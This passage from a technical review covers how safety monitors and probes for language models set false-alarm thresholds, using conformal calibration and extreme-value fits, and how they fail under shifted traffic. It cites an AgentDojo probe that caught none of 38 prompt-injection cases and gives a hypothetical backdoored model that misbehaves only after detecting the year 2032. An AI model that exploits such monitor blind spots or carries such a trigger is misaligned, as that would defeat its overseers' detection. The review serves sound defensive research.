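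The infinite-width classifier's lower confidence on SVHN gives little reason to expect it to detect SVHN better than the trained network, because both classifiers' confidence fell by similar amounts from CIFAR-10. Mean confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the calibration error, so on CIFAR-10 the infinite-width classifier's mean confidence was between 0.58 and 0.64, and the trained network's was at most 0.86. On SVHN, the infinite-width classifier's confidence was therefore 0.12 to 0.18 lower, and the trained network's was at most 0.14 lower. On CIFAR-100, the infinite-width classifier's confidence fell by at least 0.10 and the trained network's by at most 0.05. This suggests better separation, although the AUROC also depends on how widely the scores vary.

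The comparison does not isolate the effect of width, because the infinite-width classifier averages over a posterior while the trained network is a single fit. Adlam and colleagues conclude that the network is poorly calibrated partly because of how it was trained.

### Why ReLU networks stay confident far from the data

A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is affine (linear plus a constant) in each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that scaling up almost any input x by a growing factor α drives the largest class probability to 1. Once α is large enough, the scaled input stays in one region, where each logit has the form $\alpha\,V_kx+a_k$, so the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to α. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common calibration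 method, only slows the approach to 1. The theorem needs unbounded inputs, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. In RBF networks, by contrast, the class probabilities become nearly uniform far from the data.

Kristiadi and colleagues showed that a Gaussian distribution over the weights, even in the last layer alone, keeps the confidence of a two-class network below 1. When the input is scaled by a large factor α, the mean and standard deviation of the output both grow in proportion to α, so their ratio approaches a constant. If the mean is 2α and the standard deviation is α, their approximation gives a limiting confidence of 0.96. The exact average tends to 0.98, the probability that a Gaussian output falls on the same side of zero as its mean. The remaining 0.02 is a tail probability over networks, at two standard deviations from the mean. At a ratio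 of 4, this tail probability would be only 0.00003 for a Gaussian, and finite-width corrections would start to matter, but the detector would already classify the input as familiar.

A detector that uses the variance responds differently to the same input. For the ReLU kernel without biases and with a fixed training set, scaling the input by α multiplies the posterior variance by exactly α², so a distant input gets a high score. But halving every pixel value of an OOD image cuts its variance to a quarter, so the detector rates it as more familiar than the original.

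The confidence problem persists in wider networks because the variance of the infinite-width ReLU kernel also grows only quadratically. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a Gaussian process built from ReLU units that switch on at ever greater distances from the data. Its variance grows like α³, so the standard deviation eventually grows faster than the mean and the class probabilities become uniform. The added process has almost no variance near the training data and leaves the network's mean output unchanged.

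On OOD benchmarks, adding the method to a last-layer Bayesian network lowered the average FPR95 from 24.8 to 3.9 per cent on MNIST, but only from 29.8 to 29.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. Tuning the method on artificial noise images lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 24.2 per cent but slightly worsened calibration. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that last-layer methods also leave out uncertainty about the features, including the possibility that the network learned the wrong ones.

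*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) extends the uncertainty to all the weights. The method assigns variance 1 to directions in weight space that, to first order, leave the predictions on the training data unchanged, and variance 0 to the remaining directions. An input is treated as unfamiliar if moving the weights in the variance-1 directions changes the network's output on it. Miani reports state-of-the-art calibration and OOD detection for large models, using a Gaussian distribution over the weights and a score computed from the predictive variance.

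## When does a wrong tail lead to a wrong threshold?

To keep false alarms below a stated rate, an operator needs a threshold as well as a good ranking. If the threshold is computed from an assumed distribution, any error in that distribution's tail carries over to the threshold. Setting the threshold from the scores of ordinary inputs avoids this problem, but requires a great many inputs when the target rate is very low.

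Ranking inputs well does not guarantee useful alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that read a language model's activations. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the results of an AI agent's tools. At a threshold meant to give 5 per cent false alarms, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the hidden instructions at least once.

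### Assumed and measured thresholds

Suppose a detector flags scores above τ and the target false-alarm rate is α. If F is the assumed distribution of scores on ordinary inputs, the model-based threshold is

$$\tau_{\text{model}}=F^{-1}(1-\alpha),$$

which for a Gaussian is the mean plus a fixed number of standard deviations. The empirical threshold is the value that a share α of held-out ordinary scores exceeds. If future traffic resembles the held-out sample, this threshold gives the right rate up to sampling error, whatever the shape of the distribution.

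A score from a wrong model can still be given the right threshold. If a model's tail probabilities are six times too small, an operator who flags every input with a computed probability below 10⁻⁶ gets six times as many alarms as intended. Calibrating on held-out traffic instead gives a lower threshold and the intended number of alarms.

A wrong tail can lead to a wrong threshold in watermark detectors, which look for a statistical signature in machine-written text. Their standard thresholds assume that tokens in unwatermarked text are independent draws. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) notes that text generated across languages violates this assumption, so it sets its thresholds from unwatermarked text instead.

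### A one-in-a-million threshold under the prior

A test can flag an output as too large to be plausible under the prior predictive distribution. With a Gaussian prior of unit variance, a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁶ puts the threshold at 4.75σ. (The 4.9σ quoted earlier for the same probability counted both tails.) The table shows the actual false-alarm rate at this threshold, in multiples of 10⁻⁶, for a network with one hidden ReLU layer and no biases. The second column uses the first-order tail correction, and the third uses the exact distribution of S.

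| Width | First-order rate | Exact rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| 10,000 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

At width 100 the first-order figure clearly understates the problem. The tail falls so steeply that the threshold for 10⁻⁶ at this width is only half a standard deviation further out, at about 5.2σ.

These are rates over draws of the weights, not over users' queries. The two can differ, for example in a linear network with one hidden layer of 100 units whose inputs have many independent Gaussian components. Across inputs, the output of any one such network is exactly Gaussian, but its variance S varies between networks with a standard deviation of 14 per cent. At 4.75σ the average rate over networks is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. A network with S = 1 has a rate of 10⁻⁶, and networks with S one standard deviation higher or lower have rates of 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ respectively.

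The operator can correct this error without finite-width theory by estimating S from the variance of 10,000 outputs of the deployed network. This typically brings the rate within about 17 per cent of the target. The method works only because the outputs here are known to be Gaussian across inputs, which nobody can assume for a language model.

After conditioning on data, the error can be far larger. In the earlier example, where the true predictive variance was twice the Gaussian-process value, a 4.75σ threshold based on the Gaussian process would be exceeded at about 390 times the nominal rate.

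### Base rates

How much such an error costs depends on how rare unsafe queries are. If a share π of queries is unsafe, and the detector catches a share r of those, the share of alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)\,\alpha}.$$

Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day, 10 of them unsafe, and the detector catches all ten.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Genuine share of alarms |
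|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 | 1% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,000 | 0.25% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 50% |
| 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 60 | 14% |

A fourfold error in the tail roughly quadruples the reviewers' work without catching any more unsafe queries. *ConformalGuard* (2026) makes the same point about a phishing filter, where a 1 per cent false-positive rate sends 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts.

At this volume, though, the operator would notice the error within a day, because nearly all the alarms are false and there would be 4,000 of them instead of 1,000. Errors of this size are harder to notice in a service with little traffic, and more disruptive if each alarm interrupts work. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI monitors its models' activations and that staff must pause an activity if they cannot prove within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false.

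The right threshold also depends on the unit in which false alarms are counted. Gao points out that an agent's task may contain many occasions for an alarm. If each occasion independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a harmless task with 10 occasions has a 40 per cent chance of raising at least one, and a task with 20 has a 64 per cent chance. An operator who reviews whole tasks therefore has to calibrate the threshold on whole tasks.

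### How many ordinary inputs confirm a rate?

If the true false-alarm rate is α, the probability of no alarm in m independent ordinary inputs is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below α, this probability must be at most 0.05, which gives

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}\ \approx\ \frac3\alpha .$$

For α = 10⁻⁶, that means about 3 million ordinary inputs without an alarm. If one alarm occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million.

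Gao uses the same inequality for much looser targets. A rate of 5 per cent requires 59 independent cases, and a rate of 10 per cent requires 29. One of the four test settings, a benchmark of browser agents, had only 23, so the procedure set no threshold and the probe raised no alarms. Gao does not count this as a false-alarm rate of zero. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, report that a language-model classifier flagged none of 3,217 benign coding sessions, but that the 95 per cent interval for its false-alarm rate still reaches 0.12 per cent.

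Setting a threshold accurately takes more data than confirming an upper limit. *IdeaLens* (2026), which detects AI-generated ideas in writing, fits a threshold only if at least 25 false positives are expected at the target rate. Its 80,000 human-written documents allow a target as low as 0.03 per cent. By this rule, a target of 10⁻⁶ would need 25 million ordinary inputs. Even then, the realised rate would typically differ from the target by about 20 per cent, which is larger than the 3 per cent error from ignoring finite width in the ReLU layer of 10,000 units.

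A busy service collects millions of inputs in hours, but they aren't labeled as ordinary or unsafe. At one unsafe query per million, a sample of 3 million contains about three unsafe ones. If the detector works, those three have some of the highest scores, and a threshold placed above every score in the sample would miss similar queries later. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that outliers in the calibration data usually push the false-alarm rate below its target because they raise the threshold. If outliers tend to score lower than ordinary inputs, they can raise the false-alarm rate instead.

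### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns the empirical threshold into a test with a finite-sample guarantee. Take n scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ from ordinary inputs that played no part in training. For a new input with score s, compute

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

and flag the input if p ≤ α. The method assumes that the calibration inputs and an ordinary new input are exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, and if ties do not occur,

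$$\frac{\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor}{n+1}\ \le\ P(\text{false alarm})\ \le\ \alpha ,$$

a range that *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) states in this form. The distribution of the scores does not appear in it, so neither the Gaussian limit nor its corrections are relevant.

The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so with fewer than 999,999 calibration inputs, a test at α = 10⁻⁶ cannot flag any input, and the guarantee holds trivially.

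The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. With 999,999 calibration inputs, the test flags any input that scores above the largest calibration score. Its false-alarm rate then averages 10⁻⁶, but exceeds 10⁻⁶ for 37 per cent of calibration sets and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for 5 per cent. So a million inputs are enough for the conformal guarantee, but confirming with 95 per cent confidence that a particular threshold's rate is at most 10⁻⁶ takes three million.

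An unlucky calibration set affects every later decision in the same direction, because all the p-values depend on it. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that the p-values are positively dependent on one another. It also derives a confidence bound on the false-positive rate that holds for all thresholds at once, so an operator can change the threshold after seeing the calibration scores without losing the guarantee.

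Conformal methods can also directly limit the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of alarms that are false. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains how standard procedures for controlling this rate remain valid with conformal p-values. These procedures still need a lot of data. In the example with 10 unsafe queries among 10 million, suppose the operator wants a false discovery rate of at most 10 per cent. The usual Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would then need p-values of about 10⁻⁷ for the unsafe queries, which would require roughly 9 million calibration inputs.

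### Fitting the tail of the scores

Extreme-value theory offers a way to set thresholds beyond the range of the data. By the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, the amount Y by which a score exceeds a high level u has, for most common distributions, an approximately generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(Y>y)\approx\Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\beta}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here β is a scale and ξ determines the shape. As *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) sets out, there are three possibilities: a power-law tail for positive ξ, an exponential one for ξ = 0, and a tail with a finite end point for negative ξ. If a share $p_u$ of scores exceeds u, inverting the formula gives a threshold for any smaller rate α:

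$$\tau=u+\frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\Big(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\Big)^{\xi}-1\right].$$

The method assumes that the scores are independent, or that their clustering has been corrected for, and that the level u is high enough for the approximation to hold. It does not need a Gaussian process, but it extrapolates, so a small error in ξ can cause a large error in the rate. Suppose an operator fits the top 2 per cent of scores and extrapolates to a target rate of 10⁻⁶. With ξ = 0, the threshold lies 9.9β above u. If the true ξ is 0.1, the rate at that threshold is about 20 times the target, and an error of this size in ξ is typical with 100 excesses. With 10,000 excesses, the typical error falls to 0.01, which would make the rate 1.6 times the target.

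The theorem describes a limit, and scores may approach it slowly. For Gaussian scores the limiting ξ is 0, which corresponds to an exponential tail. But an exponential fit to the top 2 per cent of scores puts the one-in-a-million threshold at 5.7σ instead of 4.75σ. The true rate at 5.7σ is about 1/160 of the target. Estimating ξ from the data gives a slightly negative value and removes much of the error.

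The exponential and stretched-exponential tails of finite networks also have a limiting ξ of 0, so the three-way classification puts a narrow network in the same class as its Gaussian limit, although their probabilities at 5σ or 6σ may differ severalfold.

In practice the extrapolation can be modest. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits the tail to the top 2 per cent of scores, requires at least 30 excesses and aims for a rate of 1 per cent, half the share it fits. The paper still calls this rate a target and not a guarantee, and it refits the tail in successive time windows because a fixed threshold becomes unreliable when the scores drift.

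### When ordinary traffic changes

Held-out data are a poor guide to a threshold's false-alarm rate on a different kind of traffic. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails for AI agents, a threshold flagged none of 192 calibration replies, but then flagged 7.8 per cent of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9 per cent of another's after the request templates and source formats changed. Sampling error cannot explain the increase, since zero alarms in 192 independent replies would imply a rate below about 1.6 per cent.

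The share of messages that a threshold flags can change a lot even between two collections of chatbot conversations. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set thresholds for five monitors so that each flagged 1 per cent of harmless first messages in WildChat, a public dataset. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0 and 3.6 per cent of similarly filtered messages from another dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M.

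Probes that score every token and keep the highest values are more likely to flag longer texts, because each extra token is another chance of a high score. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One probe flagged 1.1 per cent of short harmless prompts and 82 per cent of the long ones. Averaging scores over short windows before taking the maximum largely solved the problem. The probe they selected for further experiments flagged 0.7 per cent of the short prompts and 1.2 per cent of the long ones.

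A shift can also make a threshold too strict. Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag at most 5 per cent of benign sessions in a validation set that contained many difficult cases. The probe flagged 0.56 per cent of ordinary coding sessions from another source, but 5.7 per cent of benign cybersecurity requests.

| Detector | Traffic and false-alarm rate | Other traffic and false-alarm rate |
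|---|---|---|
| Agent guardrail, two models | Calibration replies, 0% | New templates and formats, 7.8% and 35.9% |
| Five safety monitors | WildChat, 1% | LMSYS-Chat-1M, 2.0–3.6% |
| Gemini probe, worst case | Short prompts, 1.1% | Long prompts, 82% |
| Gemini probe, selected | Short prompts, 0.7% | Long prompts, 1.2% |
| Cyber probe of Alfano and colleagues | Validation sessions, 5% | Coding sessions, 0.56% |

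Several of these changes are larger than the sixfold error from ignoring finite width at 100 units, and they occur at rates thousands of times higher than one in a million. Conformal guarantees do not cover them, because the new inputs are not exchangeable with the calibration set. An extreme-value fit has the same weakness, since it describes the tail of the old scores. *ConformalGuard* likewise limits its guarantee for calibrated language-model classifiers to exchangeable data.

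### How developers calibrate deployed monitors

Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) screened both the user's input and the model's output. The developers tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most known attacks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit was that the system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more multi-turn WildChat conversations than an unguarded model. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, the system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, so the estimate is rough.

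In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set most of their thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1 per cent of WildChat. On production traffic, three systems refused 0.073, 0.038 and 0.036 per cent. Their final system screened all traffic with a linear probe and passed about 5.5 per cent of it to a larger classifier. During a month of shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05 per cent of queries.

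The cascade's first threshold can be loose because a false alarm from the probe only uses some extra computation. In an earlier two-stage version, the developers set the first stage's threshold to catch the vast majority of examples from internal attack datasets, without calibrating it on harmless traffic.

The production figures count all flags, including correct ones, so they are upper limits on the share of all traffic wrongly flagged. At 10 million queries a day, a flag rate of 0.05 per cent would produce 5,000 flags a day. If ten of these were correct, as in the example above, that would be 0.2 per cent of flags.

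Kramár and colleagues, whose results informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini, choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates on validation data, rather than aiming for a stated false-alarm rate. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless prompts that resemble attacks 2. In line with these weights, the selected probe raises false alarms on only 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts, but on 6.7 per cent of short security questions and 11.5 per cent of multi-turn security conversations.

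Alfano and colleagues built a probe for Reflection AI's Beam model with separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's assistance. They first set the two thresholds on harmless passages, then shifted both by the same amount until at most 1 or 5 per cent of 3,846 benign validation sessions raised an alarm. On test sessions from the same sources, 0.98 and 5.44 per cent of benign sessions raised an alarm, and the probe detected 80 and 94 per cent of sessions with harmful content, respectively. The stricter setting depends on the 38 highest-scoring benign validation sessions. A validation set of this size could not confirm any false-alarm rate below about 0.08 per cent.

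All of these developers set their thresholds from measured scores, not from a Gaussian process or any other assumed tail. Their target rates, from 0.1 to 5 per cent, are also well above the rates at which finite width matters most. At 0.1 per cent, a Gaussian threshold for a ReLU layer of 1,000 units would miss its target rate by only about 4 per cent.

Sometimes the boundary is mainly a policy choice. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, accepting many false positives because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. Blocked queries fall back to a less capable model. Anthropic put the share of sessions with a fallback from any of its safeguards at under 5 per cent, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced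 biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Anthropic achieved this by rewriting the rules that define harmful content and retraining the classifier on new data.

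## Can higher cumulants help estimate the probability of rare outputs?

Confirming a one-in-a-million false-alarm rate takes about three million ordinary inputs. Someone who knows the network's weights and the exact distribution of its inputs could try to calculate the rate instead. This works for wide random networks, and higher cumulants extend the calculation to probabilities too small to estimate by sampling with the same amount of computation. The calculation treats only the input as random, so the cumulants below describe how one network's outputs vary across inputs.

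### Why sampling misses rare events

The simplest estimate, known as Monte Carlo sampling, runs the network on m random inputs and counts how often the event occurs. If the event has a small probability p, the typical relative error of this estimate is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mp}} .$$

The relative error is 10 per cent when p is 100/m, 100 per cent when p is 1/m, and 1,000 per cent when p is a hundredth of 1/m. In that last case, about 99 in 100 samples of size m contain no event and give an estimate of zero, and the remaining one gives 1/m, which is a hundred times too high. Always answering zero has a relative error of exactly 100 per cent, so it has a smaller error than sampling when p is below 1/m.

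Such events matter for safety partly because they may not stay rare. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testing the model on any number of inputs from earlier years would not reveal the problem, but examining its weights might.

### One layer, step by step

Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center consider networks with N inputs, L hidden layers of N units and no biases. The weights are Gaussian with variance 2/N, and the inputs are standard Gaussian. They aim to estimate the average output of one given network over all inputs. If the last nonlinearity is a step function, which equals 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, this average is the probability of exceeding the threshold.

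Their method, cumulant propagation, carries an approximate description of the distribution of activations from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. The description uses cumulants up to some order r. With r = 2, it consists of a mean vector μ, which starts at zero, and a covariance matrix Σ, which starts at the identity matrix. Each layer then requires three steps.

1. **Apply the weights.** The incoming signals have mean $\mu'=W\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma'=W\Sigma W^\top$. This step adds no error of its own.
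2. **Average over a Gaussian.** Treat the signal arriving at unit i as a Gaussian variable $Y_i$ with mean $\mu'_i$ and variance $\Sigma'_{ii}$, and compute $a_i=\mathbb{E}[\phi(Y_i)]$, $b_i=\mathbb{E}[\phi(Y_i)^2]$ and the average slope $c_i=\mathbb{E}[\phi'(Y_i)]$.
3. **Update the description.** The new mean is $a_i$, the new variance is $b_i-a_i^2$, and the new covariance between units i and j is $c_ic_j\Sigma'_{ij}$.

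For ReLU, the averages have closed forms. With $\sigma^2=\Sigma'_{ii}$, $t=\mu'_i/\sigma$ and the Gaussian density $p_1$ and tail probability Q from earlier,

$$c=Q(-t),\qquad a=\mu'c+\sigma p_1(t),\qquad b=(\mu'^2+\sigma^2)\,c+\mu'\sigma p_1(t).$$

In the first hidden layer, the incoming signals are exactly Gaussian with mean 0 and variance close to 2. After the ReLU, a unit's activation has a mean of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68. In later layers, the incoming signals are no longer exactly Gaussian, but they stay close to Gaussian by a central limit theorem over units, because each is a weighted sum of N activations.

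The covariance rule in the third step is the first term of a series in Hermite polynomials:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi(Y_i),\phi(Y_j)\big]=\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{1}{k!}\,h_k(i)\,h_k(j)\,(\Sigma'_{ij})^k .$$

Here $h_k(i)$ is the k-th Hermite coefficient of φ, which equals the average k-th derivative of φ at $Y_i$. For two different units, $\Sigma'_{ij}$ is of order $N^{-1/2}$, so each term is smaller than the one before. At a width of 256, a typical covariance in the first layer is 0.125, and the second term of the series is about 2 per cent of the first.

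For a single unit (i = j), the terms do not shrink as the layer gets wider. The first term alone would give the ReLU unit a variance of 0.5 instead of 0.68 at any width, so the method computes variances directly from $a_i$ and $b_i$. When Wu and colleagues removed this adjustment and a related one for odd r, the error stopped falling with width.

With r = 3, the method also tracks the joint third cumulants of all triples of units. The third cumulant of an output is zero over random weights by symmetry, but it is generally nonzero over inputs, because flipping the sign of an input does not simply flip the sign of a ReLU network's output. A single network's outputs can therefore be skewed, with one tail heavier than the other.

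### Accuracy for average outputs

For a fixed depth, the mean squared error falls as $N^{-r}$. Storing the third and higher cumulants in a compressed, factorised form makes the method faster without changing its results. Wu and colleagues proved that, for polynomial activations, this version reaches a given small error $\varepsilon$ in time proportional to $N/\varepsilon^2$, whereas sampling takes time proportional to $N^2/\varepsilon^2$.

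They tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using cumulants up to order 4. They estimated the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. At width 256, the factorised versions compared with sampling at equal computation as follows.

| Hidden layers | Mean squared error relative to sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times lower |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times lower |
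| 8 | higher than sampling at order 4 |

Quasi-Monte Carlo, which replaces random inputs with more evenly spread ones, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Results for the hyperbolic tangent and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, were similar to those for ReLU. The comparison counts arithmetic operations; the method did less well in running time on a graphics processor, although it still beat sampling at two hidden layers.

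The main weakness of the cumulant estimate is that its error grows with depth, while sampling error does not. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times $(L/N)^r$, and in their experiments it grew roughly like $L^r$ in deep networks. In narrow networks, adding higher cumulants could make the estimate worse.

### The rare-event experiment

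To test estimates of rare-event probabilities, Wu and colleagues took networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and replaced the last ReLU with a step function at 3. The average output of a unit was then the probability that its input exceeded 3. They used 205 random seeds and grouped the probabilities into seven ranges, each covering a factor of ten.

The factorised method with r = 3 used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For probabilities of about two in a million, a hundred times lower than one in 5,695, its relative error was under 30 per cent. Sampling would need more than six million inputs to be as accurate. The method outperformed the four baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695.

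The table gives the order of the methods once the probability fell below one in 5,695.

| Rank | Method | How it estimates the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cumulant propagation | Calculates cumulants from the weights |
| 2 | Sampling with cumulant extrapolation | Samples the mean, variance and third cumulant of the signal before the threshold, then applies the same Hermite expansion |
| 3 | Sampling with Gaussian extrapolation | Samples the mean and variance, then assumes a Gaussian |
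| 4 | Zero | Always answers zero |
| 5 | Sampling | Counts threshold crossings |

At sufficiently small probabilities, none of the methods did much better than answering zero.

Both extrapolation baselines beat simple counting because they use the size of every sampled signal, not just whether it crossed the threshold. The Gaussian baseline did about equally well whether its mean and variance came from cumulant propagation or sampling, so most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. This is direct evidence that higher cumulants improve estimates of moderately rare events.

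The remaining gap between the first two methods is due to sampling noise. With 5,695 samples from a nearly Gaussian distribution, the estimated skewness (the third cumulant divided by the cubed standard deviation) has a standard error of about 0.03. To first order, skewness κ₃ multiplies the Gaussian tail probability at z standard deviations by

$$1+\frac{\kappa_3}{6}\,(z^2-1)\,\frac{p_1(z)}{Q(z)} .$$

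At 5σ, an error of 0.03 in the skewness changes the estimate by more than 60 per cent of the Gaussian probability. Errors in the sampled mean and variance change it by less, about 7 and 24 per cent respectively.

In the same formula, a skewness of 0.1 raises the tail probability by 44 per cent at 3σ and roughly doubles it at 4σ. A skewness of −0.1 lowers it by 44 per cent at 3σ, but at 4σ the formula gives a slightly negative probability. Higher-order terms can move this failure farther into the tail, but any truncated expansion eventually fails.

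Cumulant propagation moved the limit of useful estimates by about two standard deviations, which looks modest on a Gaussian scale. A probability of one in 5,695 lies at 3.6σ, a hundredth of that probability at 4.6σ, and a ten-thousandth of it at 5.5σ. This is a large improvement for an operator who cares about one event in a million, but it is little evidence about much rarer events.

### From random to trained networks

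The method depends on two conditions that deployed models do not meet. It needs a formula for the input distribution, such as a Gaussian, and nobody has one for users' queries. It also needs random weights to keep the activations nearly Gaussian. Training can create higher-order dependencies between units that the low-order cumulants may not capture.

Wu and colleagues used the method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, following the gradient of the calculated loss instead of a sampled one. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The calculated loss has no sampling noise, but it has a systematic error that can build up over many steps.

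The Alignment Research Center plans to handle larger trained networks by following the weights from the start of training. According to its post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the estimator would receive "advice" about which higher-order dependencies to track, and a second algorithm would update this advice after every gradient step. The advice could be a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw, although the post says this idea probably does not work exactly as stated.

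*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) gives a personal account of where this should lead. Developers would estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the advice and a description of the inputs, then train the model to reduce that estimate. They could do this before observing any failure, but they would need a formal definition of failure, which is far harder to write than a threshold on one unit.

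The plan depends on a conjecture that the organisation calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that, for any computation with a random input, some estimator based on the computation's structure is at least as accurate as sampling. For trained networks, Wu and colleagues add the condition that the estimator can use the training history.

*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) examines a stronger conjecture, that such an estimator can always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. It gives estimators that do so for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model disproved the general conjecture with a counterexample. It is still not known whether the original principle holds, or how to find the right advice for a trained network.

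### The estimation challenge at depth 32

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center also launched a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd, inviting others to improve on its methods for random networks. Entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the average activations of the last layer within a fixed computing budget. AIcrowd ranks entries by mean squared error, with a bonus for using less of the budget. Entrants may use any method, including sampling. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that its methods break down as networks get deeper, but said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

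The warm-up round used 8 layers of 256 units. Phase 1 used 32 layers of the same width, with a budget equivalent to about 65,000 runs of the network (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). AIcrowd reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, though it was still privately re-evaluating the entries at the time (*Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). For Phase 2, the organisers chose 16 layers of 1,024 units to make cumulant methods more competitive, which lowered the depth-to-width ratio L/N from 0.125 to 0.016.

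The computation required explains part of the result. Running Wu and colleagues' method with third cumulants on a network of 32 layers and 256 units takes 1.7 to 2 times the compute budget, by their operation counts. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026), an entrant's report, estimates 1.4 to 3.4 times the budget, depending on the implementation. Pepper therefore used an approximation to the third cumulants that needs fewer operations, together with learned corrections. This method's mean squared error was about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, while quasi-Monte Carlo with the same number of operations reached 3.8 × 10⁻⁶.

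Another of Pepper's experiments suggests that higher cumulants are still the right quantities to estimate. Giving a simple Gaussian recursion the true third and fourth cumulants of each unit cut its error from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. At depth 32, the difficulty was calculating those cumulants within the budget.

Pepper's measurements also show how much the tails over networks and over inputs can differ. In the last layer, the median excess kurtosis over inputs was 0.37, while the exact formula for a network of this size gives about 2.5 over random weights at one input. Much of the variation over weights changes a unit's mean and scale for all inputs at once, so it disappears when the weights are fixed.

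The contest's target is an average activation, so it does not directly test estimates of rare-event probabilities. But a method that can no longer estimate the cumulants accurately at depth 32 cannot use them to calculate a tail probability at that depth.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from observed queries

Extreme-value theory offers a way to estimate the probability of rare outputs from trained language models without analysing their weights. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a language model samples its words at random. Each query x therefore has an elicitation probability p(x), the chance that a response to it shows some unwanted behaviour. A query that produces no harmful response in a test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

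The method looks at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow as the number of queries rises. It first converts each probability into a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

which increases with p. Jones and colleagues assume that the upper tail of ψ belongs to the Gumbel class, in which the share S(ψ) of queries above a high score falls roughly exponentially. This corresponds to ξ = 0 in the generalised Pareto formula. They fit the straight line

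$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to rarer queries. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they find the point on the line where S = 1/n.

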